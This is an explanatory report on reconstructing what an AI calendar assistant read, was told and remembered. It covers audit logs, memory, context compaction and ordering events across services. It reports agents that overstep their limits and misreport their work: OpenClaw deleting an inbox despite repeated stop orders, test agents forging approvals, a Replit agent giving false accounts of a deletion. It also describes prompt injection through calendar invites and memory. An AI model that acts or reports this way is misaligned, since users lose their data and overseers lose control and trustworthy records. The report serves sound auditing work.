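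Google Vault, a tool for preserving and searching an organisation's data in legal matters, may also hold an event's earlier times, but Google's documentation of its calendar logs does not list it as a source for them. Google keeps Vault log events indefinitely, but these record what people do in Vault, such as running a search, rather than changes to the calendar. Before relying on Vault for earlier times, an organisation should move a trial event and check whether Vault can still produce the old time.

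### Fields for AI agents

Google's log now has fields that describe an assistant's actions. "By an agent" is true or false. "Agent info" can give the agent's ID, its display name and the product it belongs to. "User approved" is "True" if a user approved the action and blank otherwise.

In Ana's case, "User approved" might help show whether the assistant asked her before it moved the review. A blank field would be weak evidence that it did not ask her, because Ana might have approved the move in the assistant's own chat window, and Google might have no way of knowing about that. Google fills in the agent's product only for flows in Workspace Studio, its tool for automating office tasks, although it plans to support more agents. Google lists no agent fields for the reporting interface, so an auditor should check the administrator's console as well.

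For an assistant from another company, the older "Actor application name" field may be more useful. It identifies the third-party program that made a change and shows whether the program was impersonating a user. The administrator has to add this column to the search results. If Ana's assistant was connected to her calendar as a third-party program, the entry for 09:02:00 could list Ana as the actor and still identify the assistant, which would distinguish its edits from those she made herself in a browser.

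Exchange's log offers a similar clue, since each record gives both an account and a program. Microsoft lists no field for a user's approval among the records' main properties.

Neither log is designed to record what a program read. Google logs exports, print previews and some lookups of people's availability, but its list of logged actions has no entry for ordinary reads of calendar events. An auditor would have to find the assistant's 09:00:45 request in another record.

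### What the event and the mail can show

Someone with a personal account has no administrator to search these logs. They still have the event itself, the trash and their mail.

Calendar programs exchange events in a common format, iCalendar. Each event has a permanent ID and can include the times it was created and last changed. It can also include a *sequence number*, which starts at 0 and goes up when the organiser's software records a significant change, such as a new time. Google Calendar's programming interface also returns these details. A sample event in *Google Calendar API disallowing start/end date updates for a recurring event*, a developer's forum post, also has an *etag*, a version identifier that changes when the event does.

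These details show that an event has changed, but not its old time. Later edits also overwrite some of them. If Ana adds a note on 9 March that the review overran, the last-changed time becomes 9 March and no longer shows when the assistant edited the event.

Deleted events usually stay in the trash for a while, and a program can ask Google's API to include them in its results. The trash doesn't help with a meeting that was only moved, because moving it edits the event and puts nothing in the trash.

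Email is often the better source. Invitations and updates usually contain a block of iCalendar data, which normally includes the meeting's start and end times. Microsoft explains how to extract this block to find a meeting's ID. Ana's mailbox should have the original invitation to the client call and the update that moved it. The update's arrival time would also help show that the call moved before the assistant changed the review.

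If Ana deleted those messages from a work account, they could still be in her Deleted Items folder. Microsoft removed the 30-day limit on that folder from Exchange Online's default policy in 2015, according to Office 365 for IT Pros' *Exchange Online Retention Policies and the Deleted Items Folder* (2023). Messages now stay there indefinitely unless the organisation's policy deletes or archives them.

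An old invitation shows only the event's time when the invitation was sent. The sequence number can show whether the time changed again before the assistant acted. Suppose the invitation to the budget review has sequence number 0 and gives the time as 14:00, and the event now has number 1. If the organiser's software follows the standard, the assistant's move was the only significant change, so the review was still at 14:00 just before it. If the number is now 3, the review may have been at other times in between. An appointment that Ana made for herself, with no guests, would probably have left no email.

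### Ana's case on three dates

Suppose Ana created the budget review on 10 February 2026, nobody changed it before 2 March, and her mailbox was not on hold. The date of the audit then determines how much an auditor can learn from each log.

| Date of audit | Exchange Online | Google Calendar |
|---|---|---|
| 9 March (7 days after the move) | Both meetings' old and new times, and the order of the changes | The review's new time, and its old time from the entry for its creation |
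| 1 July (121 days) | The same records may survive for a few more days, but the review's old time may already be gone | The same as on 9 March |
| 9 December (282 days) | Nothing from 2 March | Nothing from 2 March |

On 9 March, the administrator can use either log to see that the review moved from 14:00 to 16:00. The search in Google's console covers only the last seven days by default, so the administrator should widen it to include the 10 February entry.

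The client call is harder to trace in Google. If the client uses another calendar system, the organiser's update reaches Ana's calendar by email, and Google's log labels such changes "Gmail ICS Parser". If the client also uses Google, the organiser's change may appear only in the client's log. The auditor would then need the two emails.

By 1 July, the records that Exchange made on 2 March are one day past their 120-day limit. The clean-up program processes a mailbox once every seven days, according to Microsoft's *How retention age is calculated in Exchange Online*, so an auditor might still find the records on 1 July but probably not on 8 July.

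The review's old time may disappear before the record of the move. If Exchange's copies show each meeting after a change, 14:00 appears only in the copy from 10 February, which expires on 10 June. Similarly, Google's log entry for the review's creation expires around 10 August, and its entry for the move around 2 September. If no guest replied and nobody else changed the event, an auditor who searches the log between those dates will see that the assistant moved the review to 16:00, but not its earlier time.

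By 9 December, neither calendar log has any entries left from the episode. Microsoft 365 also has a general audit log, which keeps entries for 180 days at the standard level and one year at the premium level, according to Microsoft 365 Extractor Suite's *Frequently Asked Questions*. A premium customer might still find an entry for the edit, but the log records activity and may not include the old time. If a hold had begun before 2 March and was still in force, the Versions subfolder should contain the version with the review at 14:00.

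Without a hold, Ana's mail may now be the best evidence. The two messages about the client call would show its old and new times, and an invitation to the review would show that it was scheduled for 14:00. If nobody has edited the review since, its last-changed time would still be 09:02:00 on 2 March. The auditor could then work out the order of the changes from data Ana can access herself.

### A meeting created two years earlier

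The age of the meeting can matter as much as the delay before the audit. Suppose Ana created the budget review in March 2024 and nobody moved it until the assistant did. In September 2024, Google deleted the log entry for its creation. On 9 March 2026, a week after the move, the log shows the new time of 16:00 but may have no entry with the old time. It would have one if a guest had replied or someone had changed the title within the past six months, before the move. Otherwise the auditor has to rely on an invitation from 2024, if anyone kept it.

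If Exchange copied the review before the change, the copy from 2 March shows 14:00, however old the meeting is. If it copied the review afterwards, the old time was in a copy from 2024 that expired long ago. A hold already in force on 2 March would preserve the old time, because the Versions subfolder receives the item as it was before the change.

Many meetings that old belong to a repeating series, which makes their earlier time easier to recover. When someone moves one meeting in a series, Google's record of that meeting keeps a link to the series and an "original start time", the time the meeting would have had under the series schedule. *Calendar Event Platform Data*, documentation from the software company Recall.ai, includes a sample record with both. If the budget review takes place every Thursday at 14:00 and the assistant moved only the one on 5 March, an auditor checking the event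 in December should still be able to find the 14:00 start time without an administrator's help.

However, the original start time is the series' usual time, which may differ from the time just before the assistant acted. If Ana had already moved that week's review to 11:00, the field would still show 14:00, and an auditor who relied on it would wrongly conclude that the assistant had moved the review by two hours instead of five.

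## How can an auditor find out what the assistant had read, been told and remembered?

The calendar logs can show how Ana's meetings moved, but not what the assistant read at 09:00:45, what Ana had told it on 20 February or what it had remembered. That evidence has to come from the harness or the company that runs it.

### Three strengths of evidence for a read

The weakest useful record gives only the item's *identifier*, for example "client call, read at 09:00:45". It shows that the assistant asked for the event, but the auditor still needs the calendar service's history to learn what the event contained at that moment, and that history may have expired.

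A better record adds a *version identifier*, such as the etag that Google Calendar returns with an event. The client call had one etag until 09:01:30 and another afterwards. If the harness saved the first, the auditor can see that the assistant had the version from before the organiser's update, which is enough to expose the stale read. But an etag doesn't contain the event's details, so the auditor still needs a copy of the old version to find out what time it gave for the call.

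The best evidence is the *content returned*, the text of the reply as the harness received it. It remains useful after the calendar's own history has gone, and it covers requests that are not about a single item, such as "list Thursday's events". If Ana's Thursday had been empty, a record of item identifiers would contain nothing, just as if the assistant had never looked. A hash of the reply could only confirm that a rebuilt copy matched it.

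An identifier is less useful to the auditor when the item can change. A received email normally stays as it arrived, so its identifier leads to the right text as long as the message is still in the mailbox. A calendar event or shared document may have changed several times since the assistant read it, so its identifier may lead to a different version.

### What the Copilot, Gemini and Claude records contain

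The audit records for Copilot, the assistant in Microsoft's office programs, have a field called AccessedResources. Microsoft says this field lists the files, emails and other resources that Copilot used for a response. Each entry can give the resource's identifier and name, whether Copilot read, created or modified it, and whether the attempt succeeded. Microsoft lists no field for the resource's version or the content Copilot received.

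It also doesn't list a separate time for each resource. One audit record typically covers one prompt and its response. If Ana's assistant were Copilot, and it checked and then changed her calendar in answer to a single prompt, one record might list both actions without showing that they were 75 seconds apart.

The same records give an identifier for each prompt and response but not the text. Microsoft copies the text to a hidden folder in the user's mailbox, where compliance staff can search it with eDiscovery, a set of tools for collecting evidence. *Collecting Microsoft 365 Copilot Data with Microsoft Purview eDiscovery* (davidrobbins, 2026) has a table showing where Microsoft stores each kind of Copilot data. Combining the two sources would give an auditor what Ana typed and what Copilot answered, but not what the calendar returned. The list of resources has also been incomplete at times.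 *Microsoft Fixes Copilot Audit Records* (Microsoft 365 for IT Pros, 2025) describes a gap, since fixed, in the records of SharePoint files that Copilot used.

Google records reads by its assistant, Gemini, in the logs of the service that holds the data. When Gemini uses Google Drive files to answer a question, the Drive log shows an "item content accessed" event for each file (Google, 2024). Google has added a similar event for Gmail, "message content accessed", which names Gemini as the application (*Updates to Gmail log events*, 2025).

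For an email, that event is fairly strong evidence of what the assistant read, since the message will not have changed. For a Drive file, the auditor would have to match the time of the event against the file's version history. Neither announcement mentions Calendar, so if Gemini read Ana's calendar for Thursday, her administrator might find no record of it.

Anthropic provides more through its Compliance API, which organisations use to retrieve records of how their staff use Claude. In August 2026 it extended the API to Claude Code and to Cowork, its agent for office work. According to Anthropic's *Compliance API coverage extends to Claude Cowork and Claude Code*, each session is returned as one transcript containing the prompts, the responses and the content of tool calls, with timestamps and the user's verified identity. The tool calls include those made through MCP, a common standard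 for connecting assistants to outside services such as calendars.

"Tool calls content" could mean only the requests, or both the requests and the replies. An organisation can find out which by running a test session and looking for a known event in the transcript. The coverage is in beta for Enterprise customers and excludes Claude Code on the web and sessions that run through the clouds of Amazon, Google or Microsoft.

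| Record | Identifier | Exact version | Content returned | What it might show of the 09:00:45 read |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copilot audit record | Yes | No | No | That Copilot read an event, with no separate time |
| Google's Drive and Gmail logs | Yes | Only by matching times with a file's history; rarely needed for mail | No | Nothing |
| Claude session transcript | If the call or its reply includes one | If the reply includes one | Yes, if the transcript includes replies | The two overlapping meetings, with a time |

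### Reads that return only part of the data

The assistant may have received less than the record of a read suggests, because tools often limit how much they return at once. In *Lost in Context Compaction*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) gave a mail assistant an inbox of 460 messages and a tool that listed at most 25 at a time, so the assistant needed 19 calls to see them all. In earlier versions of the experiment, the assistant could decide it had finished before it had listed every message, so the researchers had their scripted user report how many were left.

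An auditor should therefore check whether more pages followed the one in a reply. In the experiment, the auditor could work this out because each reply included the total size of the inbox and the position of the page. If a tool returns neither, the auditor can't tell from the reply whether a list of Ana's meetings is complete or cut off.

Searches cause a related problem, because many tools return titles and short extracts, and the assistant may act on an extract without opening the item. Suppose the client had written to Ana, "Thursday's call stands unless you hear from me on Monday", and the extract ended after "stands". If the assistant didn't open the message, it would have missed the condition that the auditor can now read in the mailbox.

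Permissions also limit what a read returns. People often share their calendars as free/busy only, so that others can see when they are occupied but not why. With this kind of access to a colleague's calendar, the assistant would have seen that the colleague was busy at 15:00 but not that the entry said "Lunch, can move". An auditor with full access to that calendar would see the entry's text and might judge the assistant too harshly.

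The harness can also remove a reply after receiving it. *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly* (Salle, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2026) tests a method that keeps the last exchange and about 40,000 tokens (word fragments) of recent tool output. It replaces older output with a note that the content has been cleared, but keeps the name and details of each call in the context. Ana's assistant probably still had the 09:00:45 reply 75 seconds later, but an assistant that spends an hour on a large inbox may make its last decisions without the replies it received at the start.

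### Invitations that change after the assistant reads them

Anyone who can send Ana an invitation can usually put text in her calendar, and a hostile sender can use the event's description for prompt injection. As the event's organiser, the sender can edit the description or cancel the event once the assistant has read it, so that the auditor looking on 9 March would find a harmless meeting or none at all.

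An identifier would then lead the auditor to the cleaned-up event. A version identifier would show that the event had changed since the assistant read it, which is grounds for suspicion, but it wouldn't recover the earlier text. For that, the auditor needs the content the assistant received or, failing that, the original invitation email, if it included the same description and nobody has deleted it.

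Copilot's audit records include a flag for each resource in which Microsoft detected an injection attempt. An investigator can use the flag to find the resource, but the flag doesn't preserve the text, and a missing flag means only that Microsoft didn't detect an attempt.

The text may also survive in the assistant's memory. *Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Shah and Kathrotia, 2026) cites an experiment in which a web agent read a manipulated product page, saved the page's instructions to memory and recalled them later on other websites. An auditor should search the stored memories for odd instructions even if the calendar appears to contain none.

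### Instructions, memories and the model

Much of what influences an assistant does not appear in the calendar. Its *system instructions* are standing text that the operator supplies, often with files of rules and descriptions of the available tools. The operator can change any of these overnight. User instructions, such as Ana's sentence of 20 February, may be in the conversation in which the assistant acted or in one that ended days earlier. The provider may also have changed the model. Copilot's audit records include the model's name and version, but Anthropic's description of its session transcripts does not mention the model version, system instructions or stored memories.

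Memories are the hardest of these to recover as they stood on a past date. Many assistants keep short notes between sessions, such as "Ana prefers afternoon meetings", and revise them as they get new information. Copilot stores its notes in a hidden folder of the user's mailbox, and administrators can search and export them with eDiscovery. An export on 9 March would give Ana's administrator the notes as they stood that day.

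The notes of 2 March may be gone by then. Microsoft says the retention policies an organisation sets for its other Copilot data don't apply to memories. Memories also fall outside legal holds, according to Collab365's *Microsoft releases guide for collecting Copilot data in eDiscovery searches*. A feature that would preserve earlier versions of memories was still in development in August, according to a Microsoft roadmap entry (2026).

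Current notes can therefore mislead. Suppose Ana complained on 3 March and the assistant then saved the note "Always ask before moving the budget review". An auditor who found the undated note on 9 March would think the assistant already had it when it moved the meeting.

### How a memory loses its source

Even a dated memory may not show where it came from. Assistants commonly create memories by *consolidation*, in which a model reads earlier conversations and tool results and writes short notes for later use. Suppose a colleague emails Ana, "I'm sure you won't mind if the budget review moves." The resulting note might read "Ana doesn't mind if the budget review moves", omitting that the claim came from her colleague. With that note in its context, the assistant could move the review without asking Ana and appear to have her permission.

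Zhan, Guo and colleagues (2026) call this *authority collapse* in *When Memory Becomes Authority*. In their calendar example, a tool reports that a slot is free, but that doesn't mean the user wants to book it.

To measure the problem, they built 350 pairs of conversation histories. Both histories in a pair contained the same claim, but in one the user stated it directly, while in the other it came only from a source that could not speak for the user, such as a third party's report or a suggestion by the assistant. They then had seven models write memories under seven sets of instructions, most adapted from widely used memory systems. In 48 of the 49 combinations of model and instructions, at least one claim from the weaker source became a memory with more authority than its source allowed. The remaining combination avoided this only because it kept none of those claims.

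The count of 48 refers to combinations, and the share of claims affected was much smaller. On average, 17.8% of the claims from weaker sources gained authority, 8.2% were still properly limited, and the other 74.0% were not kept in memory. When the models did keep such a claim, they dropped its limits more than two-thirds of the time.

The lost limits affected later actions. When Zhan and colleagues supplied memories without any source, models could not tell authorised actions from unauthorised ones, taking the action in 49.4% of cases where the user had authorised it and 50.3% where the user had not. Naming the source in the text of the memory reduced the rate of unauthorised actions only to 40.5%. An explicit label showing what the memory could authorise reduced it to 5.8%, even when the text named no source.

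An auditor who reads "Ana doesn't mind if the budget review moves" is in the same position as those models. To find out whether Ana ever said so, the auditor needs a link from the memory to the message it came from. Shah and Kathrotia recommend keeping such messages as long as the memory exists.

### How compaction loses an instruction

Compaction can remove an instruction within a single long session. It usually works like this:

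1. The harness keeps count of the tokens in the context. Compaction starts when ℓ(H) ≥ α · L, where ℓ(H) is the length of the history, L is the most the model can take in, and α is a fraction that the harness sets. With a limit of 128,000 tokens and α at 0.8, compaction starts at about 102,000 tokens. Salle and colleagues put the usual fraction at 90–95%.
2. The harness asks a model, usually the one doing the work, to summarise everything so far.
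3. The harness starts a new context with the system instructions, the summary and a request to continue. It may keep the original messages on disk.
4. When the context fills up again, the model writes a new summary from the old one and the work done since. If the old summary left out an instruction, the new one will too, unless someone has repeated it.

Salle and colleagues suggest that a model writing a summary focuses on what it needs to continue the task. An assistant can keep organising Ana's week without knowing that it should ask her first. *The Compaction Cliff in Long-Running AI Agent Memory* (2026) adds that a compactor that cannot recognise safety rules shortens them at the same rate as the surrounding text.

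To measure the losses, Wang and colleagues built a test suite called ConPACT. They wrote 15 instructions that should apply for a whole session, such as to wait for approval before sending a message or making a change. They inserted these into long records of chats, tool use and online research, ran several compaction methods on the records, and used a model to judge whether each instruction was still present. On average, the methods kept 17% of the instructions.

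The results varied widely around that average. GPT-5.4-mini kept up to 98% of the instructions in one setting and as few as 6.7% in another. Fewer instructions were kept from long histories than from short ones, and instructions near the beginning were usually kept less often than recent ones. Emphatic wording helped somewhat. In a separate test of 126 instructions from real software projects, no method kept more than 28.6%.

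Fewer instructions may be lost in everyday use. Most of ConPACT's long histories were separate conversations joined together, so an early instruction could look irrelevant by the end. Salle and colleagues examined 44 real coding sessions in which users had given 269 instructions before a compaction. The next summary kept 81% of those instructions.

Even there, instructions like Ana's were much more likely to be lost than others. The summaries lost 6.2% of instructions about what to build, compared with 35.9% of those about how to work and 36.8% of those about what to leave alone. These figures cover a single compaction, and an always-on assistant could go through many in ten days. In another of their tests, the task came with three rules against cheating. The first summary had lost an average of 0.92 of these rules, and the tenth had lost 1.93.

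In that test, GPT-5.3-Codex left out an average of 2.73 of the three rules per summary, while Claude Opus 4.6 left out 0.51. An auditor who suspects compaction therefore needs to know which model wrote the summary, and that may not be the model that made the decision.

Compaction also makes a full transcript easy to misread. If the harness or the provider saved every message, the transcript of Ana's session still contains her instruction of 20 February, but the model may have had only a summary that left it out. An auditor who reads the transcript would then wrongly conclude that the model had the instruction and ignored it.

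### Summer Yue's inbox

In February 2026, Summer Yue, a director of alignment at Meta, described an incident that looked very much like compaction loss. She had asked OpenClaw, an open-source personal agent, to suggest what to archive or delete from her inbox, but to do nothing until she told it to. This had worked for weeks on a small test inbox. In posts that Willison (2026) reproduces, she wrote that her real inbox was large enough to trigger compaction, during which the agent lost her original instruction.

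The agent then began deleting her mail. The screenshot she published shows that she asked at 6:00 pm what it was doing and told it to stop at 6:01, 6:02 and 6:03, while it kept issuing commands to clear out old messages. She could not stop it from her phone and had to run to the computer it was on.

Accounts differ on how many emails the agent deleted. Windows Central's *Meta's safety director handed OpenClaw AI agents the keys to her emails* reports hundreds. Kate Crawford, a researcher quoted by Ahmed (2026) in *The world's largest tech gathering is talking about 'accountability laundering'*, spoke of the entire inbox being deleted. She called for an end-to-end audit to show what went wrong and who was responsible. A list of the agent's successful delete calls would show how many emails it removed.

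Yue's explanation is plausible, but the published messages don't include the summary that would confirm it. Compaction would not fully explain the incident anyway. Yue had earlier removed every instruction to "be proactive" that she could find in the agent's files, and she wondered afterwards whether she had missed one, which a dated copy of those files would show.

Yue's messages telling the agent to stop are harder to explain. She sent them after the deletions had begun, so the earlier compaction cannot have removed them. The model may have received them and kept deleting, or the harness may have held them back until a series of commands had finished. To tell which happened, an auditor would need to know when she sent each message and when it entered the model's context.

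Wang and colleagues based an experiment on this incident. They gave the open-weight model gpt-oss-120b a similar instruction, let it work through an inbox of 460 messages, and compacted the context into a summary once. They did this 20 times and continued from each summary in five ways, which gave 100 sessions. The agent never deleted anything without approval before compaction, but it did so afterwards in 30 of the 100 sessions.

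The agent deleted mail in 28 of the 75 sessions where the instruction was missing from the summary (37%), and in two of the 25 where it was still there (8%). Losing the instruction therefore made a violation much more likely, although the 100 sessions used only 20 separate summaries.

When the researchers repeated the instruction right after compaction, the agent still deleted mail in 13 of 100 sessions. In one case, the agent itself wrote something resembling an approval and then deleted a message. In another, it asked for confirmation and called the delete tool at the same time. An auditor who finds an approval in a log should therefore check that it came from the user and preceded the action.

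### Which record would explain Ana's case?

The same failure could explain why Ana's assistant didn't ask her. She gave the instruction on 20 February, and before 2 March a summary may have replaced it with something like "Keep Ana's calendar free of clashes". The assistant would then have had a reason to move the review and no sign that it should check with her first.

To check this, an auditor needs the exact context the harness sent to the model for the decision at 09:02:00. If the instruction is in that context, compaction didn't remove it. If it is missing, the earlier summaries and memories can show when it was lost.

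| Instruction in the context at 09:02:00 | What the earlier records show | Most likely fault |
|---|---|---|
| Present in full | Nothing further needed | The model did not follow it |
| Present but weaker, such as "Ana likes to hear about changes" | A summary that introduced the weaker wording | Compaction changed its meaning |
| Missing | A summary that left it out | Compaction lost it |
| Missing | A stored memory that contains it | The harness did not retrieve the memory |
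| Missing | No summary or memory that ever contained it | The harness never carried it over from the earlier conversation |

If nobody saved the context, an auditor who knows how the harness assembled it may be able to rebuild it from the system instructions, the last summary before the decision, any memories the harness had loaded, and every message and tool result between that summary and the decision. Shah and Kathrotia propose that harnesses also record, at each compaction, which of the user's constraints the summary kept or dropped, with a pointer to the full transcript and a hash of it. In Ana's case, this record would show the date on which a summary dropped her instruction. The record can be wrong, because a summary may paraphrase an instruction and a model then has to judge whether the meaning survived.

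An auditor who has none of these records should not assume that compaction was to blame, because models also break rules that are still in their context. *Omission Constraints Decay While Commission Constraints Persist in Long-Context LLM Agents* reports 4,416 trials with 12 models, in which compliance with rules against doing something fell from 73% at the fifth turn of a conversation to 33% at the sixteenth. Compliance with rules that required an action stayed at 100%. Ana's instruction contains both kinds of rule, since it required the assistant to ask and forbade it to move the review before asking. After ten days of conversation, the assistant could have broken the instruction without any compaction.

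### Why not ask the assistant?

If Ana asked the assistant why it moved the meeting, the model would probably write a fluent answer, but it would do so in a new run, from whatever the harness supplied that day. If it had only the calendar of 9 March, it might say that it wanted to give her a free afternoon. If it had a summary that mentioned a clash with the client call, it might give the right reason, but only by repeating the summary.

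A summary may be wrong. *Compaction as Epistemic Failure* (2026) documents Claude Code sessions in which commands timed out and produced only part of their output. The summaries recorded that output as confirmed results, and later sessions and newer models accepted it without checking. An assistant that relied on such a summary would give a false account of its work, and nothing in its context would reveal the error.

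Windows Central reports that when Yue confronted her agent, it admitted violating her instruction, apologised, and said it had saved a "hard rule" to its memory to get explicit approval in future. The admission doesn't show whether the instruction was missing from the agent's context or present and ignored, since a model faced with the deletions and an angry user might well apologise in either case. Anyone with access to the agent's memory files could check whether it had saved the rule. Windows Central also recalls a 2025 incident in which a coding agent from the company Replit made a destructive deletion and then gave false accounts of it.

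Shah and Kathrotia want the harness to write the audit records because the model may misreport what it read or why it acted. An explanation can still give the auditor something to check. One that the assistant wrote at 09:02:00, before it moved the review, deserves more weight than one from 9 March, because the model produced the earlier one from the same context as the decision. If that earlier explanation mentioned an overlap from 14:30 to 15:00, the auditor could check it against the reply from 09:00:45 to confirm that the assistant had received two overlapping meetings.

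## How can records from several services be put in the right order?

Suppose Ana's assistant also books a room for the budget review. It finds the price in her mail, checks the team's spending in a shared spreadsheet and pays a deposit through a payment service. An auditor who wants all the data as it stood at 09:02:00 has to get records from four services, perhaps run by four companies. Each service has its own clock and log, and new entries take longer to appear in some logs than in others.

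The assistant never read all four services at the same moment. When it moved the review, its context could have held a calendar reply from 09:00:45, an email it fetched at 08:50 and a spreadsheet it read on Friday. Together, these may not match the state of the services at any one time, so the auditor has to put the individual reads and changes in order.

Log delays are the easiest part of this to handle, because an auditor can wait. Google makes Gmail, Drive and Gemini log entries available within a couple of minutes, but calendar entries can take a couple of hours. Microsoft typically needs 60 to 90 minutes for Exchange, SharePoint and Teams, and doesn't commit to a specific time. Someone who investigated at 09:30 that Monday might find the organiser's email in the Gmail log but no calendar log entry showing that the call had moved. By 9 March, any delayed entry should have appeared.

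### A clock that runs 90 seconds fast

Wrong clocks are harder to notice. Suppose the harness's clock runs 90 seconds fast and the calendar service's clock is right:

| Event | Calendar service's log | Harness's log |
|---|---|---|
| The assistant reads Ana's Thursday | No entry | 09:02:15 |
| The organiser's update moves the client call | 09:01:30 | No entry |
| The assistant moves the budget review | 09:02:00 | 09:03:30 |

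An auditor might take the times of the assistant's actions from the harness and the time of the organiser's update from the service. Sorted by those times, the call moved at 09:01:30, the assistant read the calendar at 09:02:15, and it moved the review at 09:03:30. The assistant then seems to have seen that the clash was gone and moved the review anyway. Its developer would look for a fault in the model, when the fault was a stale read.

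The auditor can compare the two systems' clocks using the move of the review, which both recorded. The harness logged it at 09:03:30 and the service at 09:02:00, so the harness's clock was 90 seconds ahead. Subtracting 90 seconds from the harness's time for the read gives 09:00:45, which is before the organiser's update.

The auditor can also work out how precise this correction is. The service must have made the change after the harness sent the request and before the harness received the reply. Let s and r be the times of sending and receiving by the harness's clock, and c the time of the change by the service's clock. The harness's clock is then ahead by an amount d, where:

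s − c ≤ d ≤ r − c

If the harness sent the request at 09:03:29.8 and received the reply at 09:03:30.3, its clock was between 89.8 and 90.3 seconds ahead. So the read happened between 09:00:44.7 and 09:00:45.2, about 45 seconds before the update. If the read and the update had been only a fifth of a second apart, an auditor could not have told from this match which came first.

One match between the logs measures the clock error only at that moment. If the harness's computer had corrected its clock between the read and the move, the move would have the same time in both logs, and the auditor could miss that the read's logged time was 90 seconds off. A match closer to the read would prevent this mistake, and the calendar's reply may provide one. *DATE-HEADER*, a test page for web servers, quotes the current web standard's rule that a server with a clock must put a date and time in every successful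 response. If the harness saved that date and time with the reply, the auditor has the calendar service's own time for the read.

The text of a reply can show whether it came before or after a change, without relying on a clock. Here the reply shows the client call on Thursday, but the service had moved the call to Friday by 09:01:30. Unless the service answered from an out-of-date copy, it must have produced the reply before then, so the logged time of 09:02:15 suggests that a clock is wrong. An auditor whose only record is "calendar read, 09:02:15" can't make this check.

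Email can also link two logs, though less precisely. Google's calendar log records the email notifications sent when an event changes, and the recipient's mail service may log their arrival. If a notification is logged as sent at 09:02:00 and as received at 09:02:40, the gap could come from slow delivery, a difference between the clocks, or both. A logged arrival before 09:02:00 would mean at least one clock was wrong.

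### Ordering events without clocks

Lamport (1978), in *Time, Clocks, and the Ordering of Events in a Distributed System*, defines an order that doesn't depend on clocks. The definition applies to separate processes that communicate by messages, such as a harness and a calendar service. Event a *happened before* event b in any of these cases:

1. Both are in the same process, and a comes first.
2. a is the sending of a message, and b is the receipt of that message.
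3. a happened before some other event, which happened before b.

If neither event happened before the other, they are *concurrent*, which means that neither could have influenced the other. They need not have taken place at the same instant.

In Ana's case, the service sent its reply at 09:00:45 and applied the organiser's update at 09:01:30. It sent the harness nothing between that update and the assistant's decision to move the review, so no chain of messages leads from one to the other. The update and the decision are concurrent, even though the update came first by the clock, and the assistant could not have known that the call had moved. If the harness had read the calendar again at 09:01:45, there would have been a chain, and the auditor could reasonably ask why the assistant went ahead. But a chain shows only that the information could have reached the assistant before it decided,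 and the model may still have overlooked it.

Lamport also describes a counter that follows this order. Each process raises its counter between events and attaches the current value to every message it sends. When a process receives a message, it raises its own counter above the value in the message. If event a happened before event b, a has the lower number, but a lower number doesn't prove that a happened before b. Sorting by these numbers, with an arbitrary rule for ties, puts the events in a single list, but the order of concurrent events in that list is meaningless.

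A merged audit log can mislead in the same way, because listing events one per line implies an order that may not be the real one. The real order can matter a great deal. In *Auditing Action Settlement in LLM Agent Environments*, Chen, Ye and colleagues (2026) had six simulated agents propose moves at the same time, then processed the proposals one by one in all 720 possible orders. In one of their set-ups, the same proposals led to six different final arrangements. When two programs change the same calendar, the auditor should take the order from the calendar service, which had to apply one change before the other.

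The method also misses messages that no log contains. If the client phoned Ana and she told the assistant through an app that keeps no history, the assistant knew about the change, but the records contain no chain of messages connecting the two. Lamport recommends synchronised physical clocks when the order users perceive differs from the order in the system's messages.

### Snapshots that contain an effect without its cause

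Combining old versions from several services is a separate task from putting events in order. *Distributed Snapshots* (Chandy and Lamport, 1985) compares it to photographing a sky full of migrating birds. The sky is too big for one photograph, the photographers can't all shoot at the same instant, and the birds keep moving, but the combined photographs must still form a meaningful picture.

Under their test, the combined picture must not show more messages received than sent on any channel between two processes, because that would be an effect without its cause. A set of snapshots that passes this test is now called a *consistent cut*, a term used in university course material such as Blanton's *Global States* (2021).

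An auditor can break the rule by asking two services for their state at the same clock time. Suppose the assistant moves the review from 14:00 to 16:00 at 09:02:00, and the calendar service emails Ana a notice that reaches her mailbox two seconds later. Her mail service's clock is ten seconds slow, so it records the arrival as 09:01:52. If the auditor asks both services for their state at 09:01:55, the calendar shows the review at 14:00, but the mailbox already contains the notice of the move. The auditor might suspect that someone forged the notice and the assistant acted on it.

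The opposite mismatch, where the calendar shows 16:00 but the notice isn't in the mailbox yet, breaks no rule because the notice may still be on its way. Chandy and Lamport therefore treat messages in transit as part of the system's state. An auditor who forgets about them might report that the service never sent the notice.

They also give an algorithm that produces a consistent picture while the system keeps running:

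1. One process records its own state. Before sending anything else, it sends a special message, called a marker, along each of its outgoing channels.
2. A process that receives a marker before it has recorded its state does so immediately and records that channel as empty. It then sends markers of its own.
3. If a process has already recorded its state when a marker arrives, it records the messages that came along that channel after its own snapshot and before the marker. These were the messages in transit.

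Chandy and Lamport prove that the system could have been in the recorded state, though it may never have been. This is because the recorded state is reachable from the state in which the algorithm started, and the state in which the algorithm finished is reachable from the recorded state.

An auditor can't run this algorithm across Ana's services because it requires every process to cooperate and every channel to deliver all its messages in the order sent. Independent companies would have to agree on markers and build them into their products, and ordinary email can arrive out of order or not at all. The algorithm also records the system as it runs, whereas the auditor arrives a week later.

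The auditor can still apply the test afterwards by checking that, for each message received in the combined picture, the picture also shows it being sent. If it doesn't, they take a later version of the sender's data or an earlier version of the receiver's. In the example, the calendar at 09:02:05 fits the mailbox, because the mail service recorded 09:01:55 when the time was really 09:02:05.

### Identifiers shared between logs

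To apply that test, an auditor has to know which sent message matches which received one. Times are unreliable for matching them when an assistant makes many similar calls within a few seconds. The harness can instead give each request a unique label, called a *request identifier*. If the harness and the service both log the label, the auditor can match their records by searching for it.

A match proves that the sending came before the receipt, whatever the clocks show, and gives the two times needed to correct them. It can also show whether two identical edits came from two decisions or from one request that the harness sent twice. But it doesn't recover the data any service held at the time, so the auditor still needs the old versions.

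Microsoft has introduced something similar for whole sessions. When a user signs in through Entra ID, Microsoft's identity service, the session gets a unique identifier, which other services copy into their audit events (Office 365 for IT Pros, *Entra ID Introduces Linkable Token Identifiers for Audit Events*, 2025). Microsoft lists five logs that include these identifiers: Entra sign-ins, Exchange Online, Teams, SharePoint Online and Microsoft Graph, the interface that programs use to reach Microsoft 365 data. Microsoft also describes a case in which an attacker stole someone's credentials, started a new session and moved on to Graph. Investigators previously traced such attacks by joining tables from different logs, often with limited accuracy.

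Microsoft's sign-in log also shows a *unique token identifier*, which narrows a search to the activity that used one access token, the digital pass a program presents with its requests. One token can cover many tool calls, so the identifier is less exact than a label for each request. The identifiers cover only Microsoft's services. If Ana's calendar is with Microsoft and her payment service is run by another company, the harness's log may be the only one that covers both.

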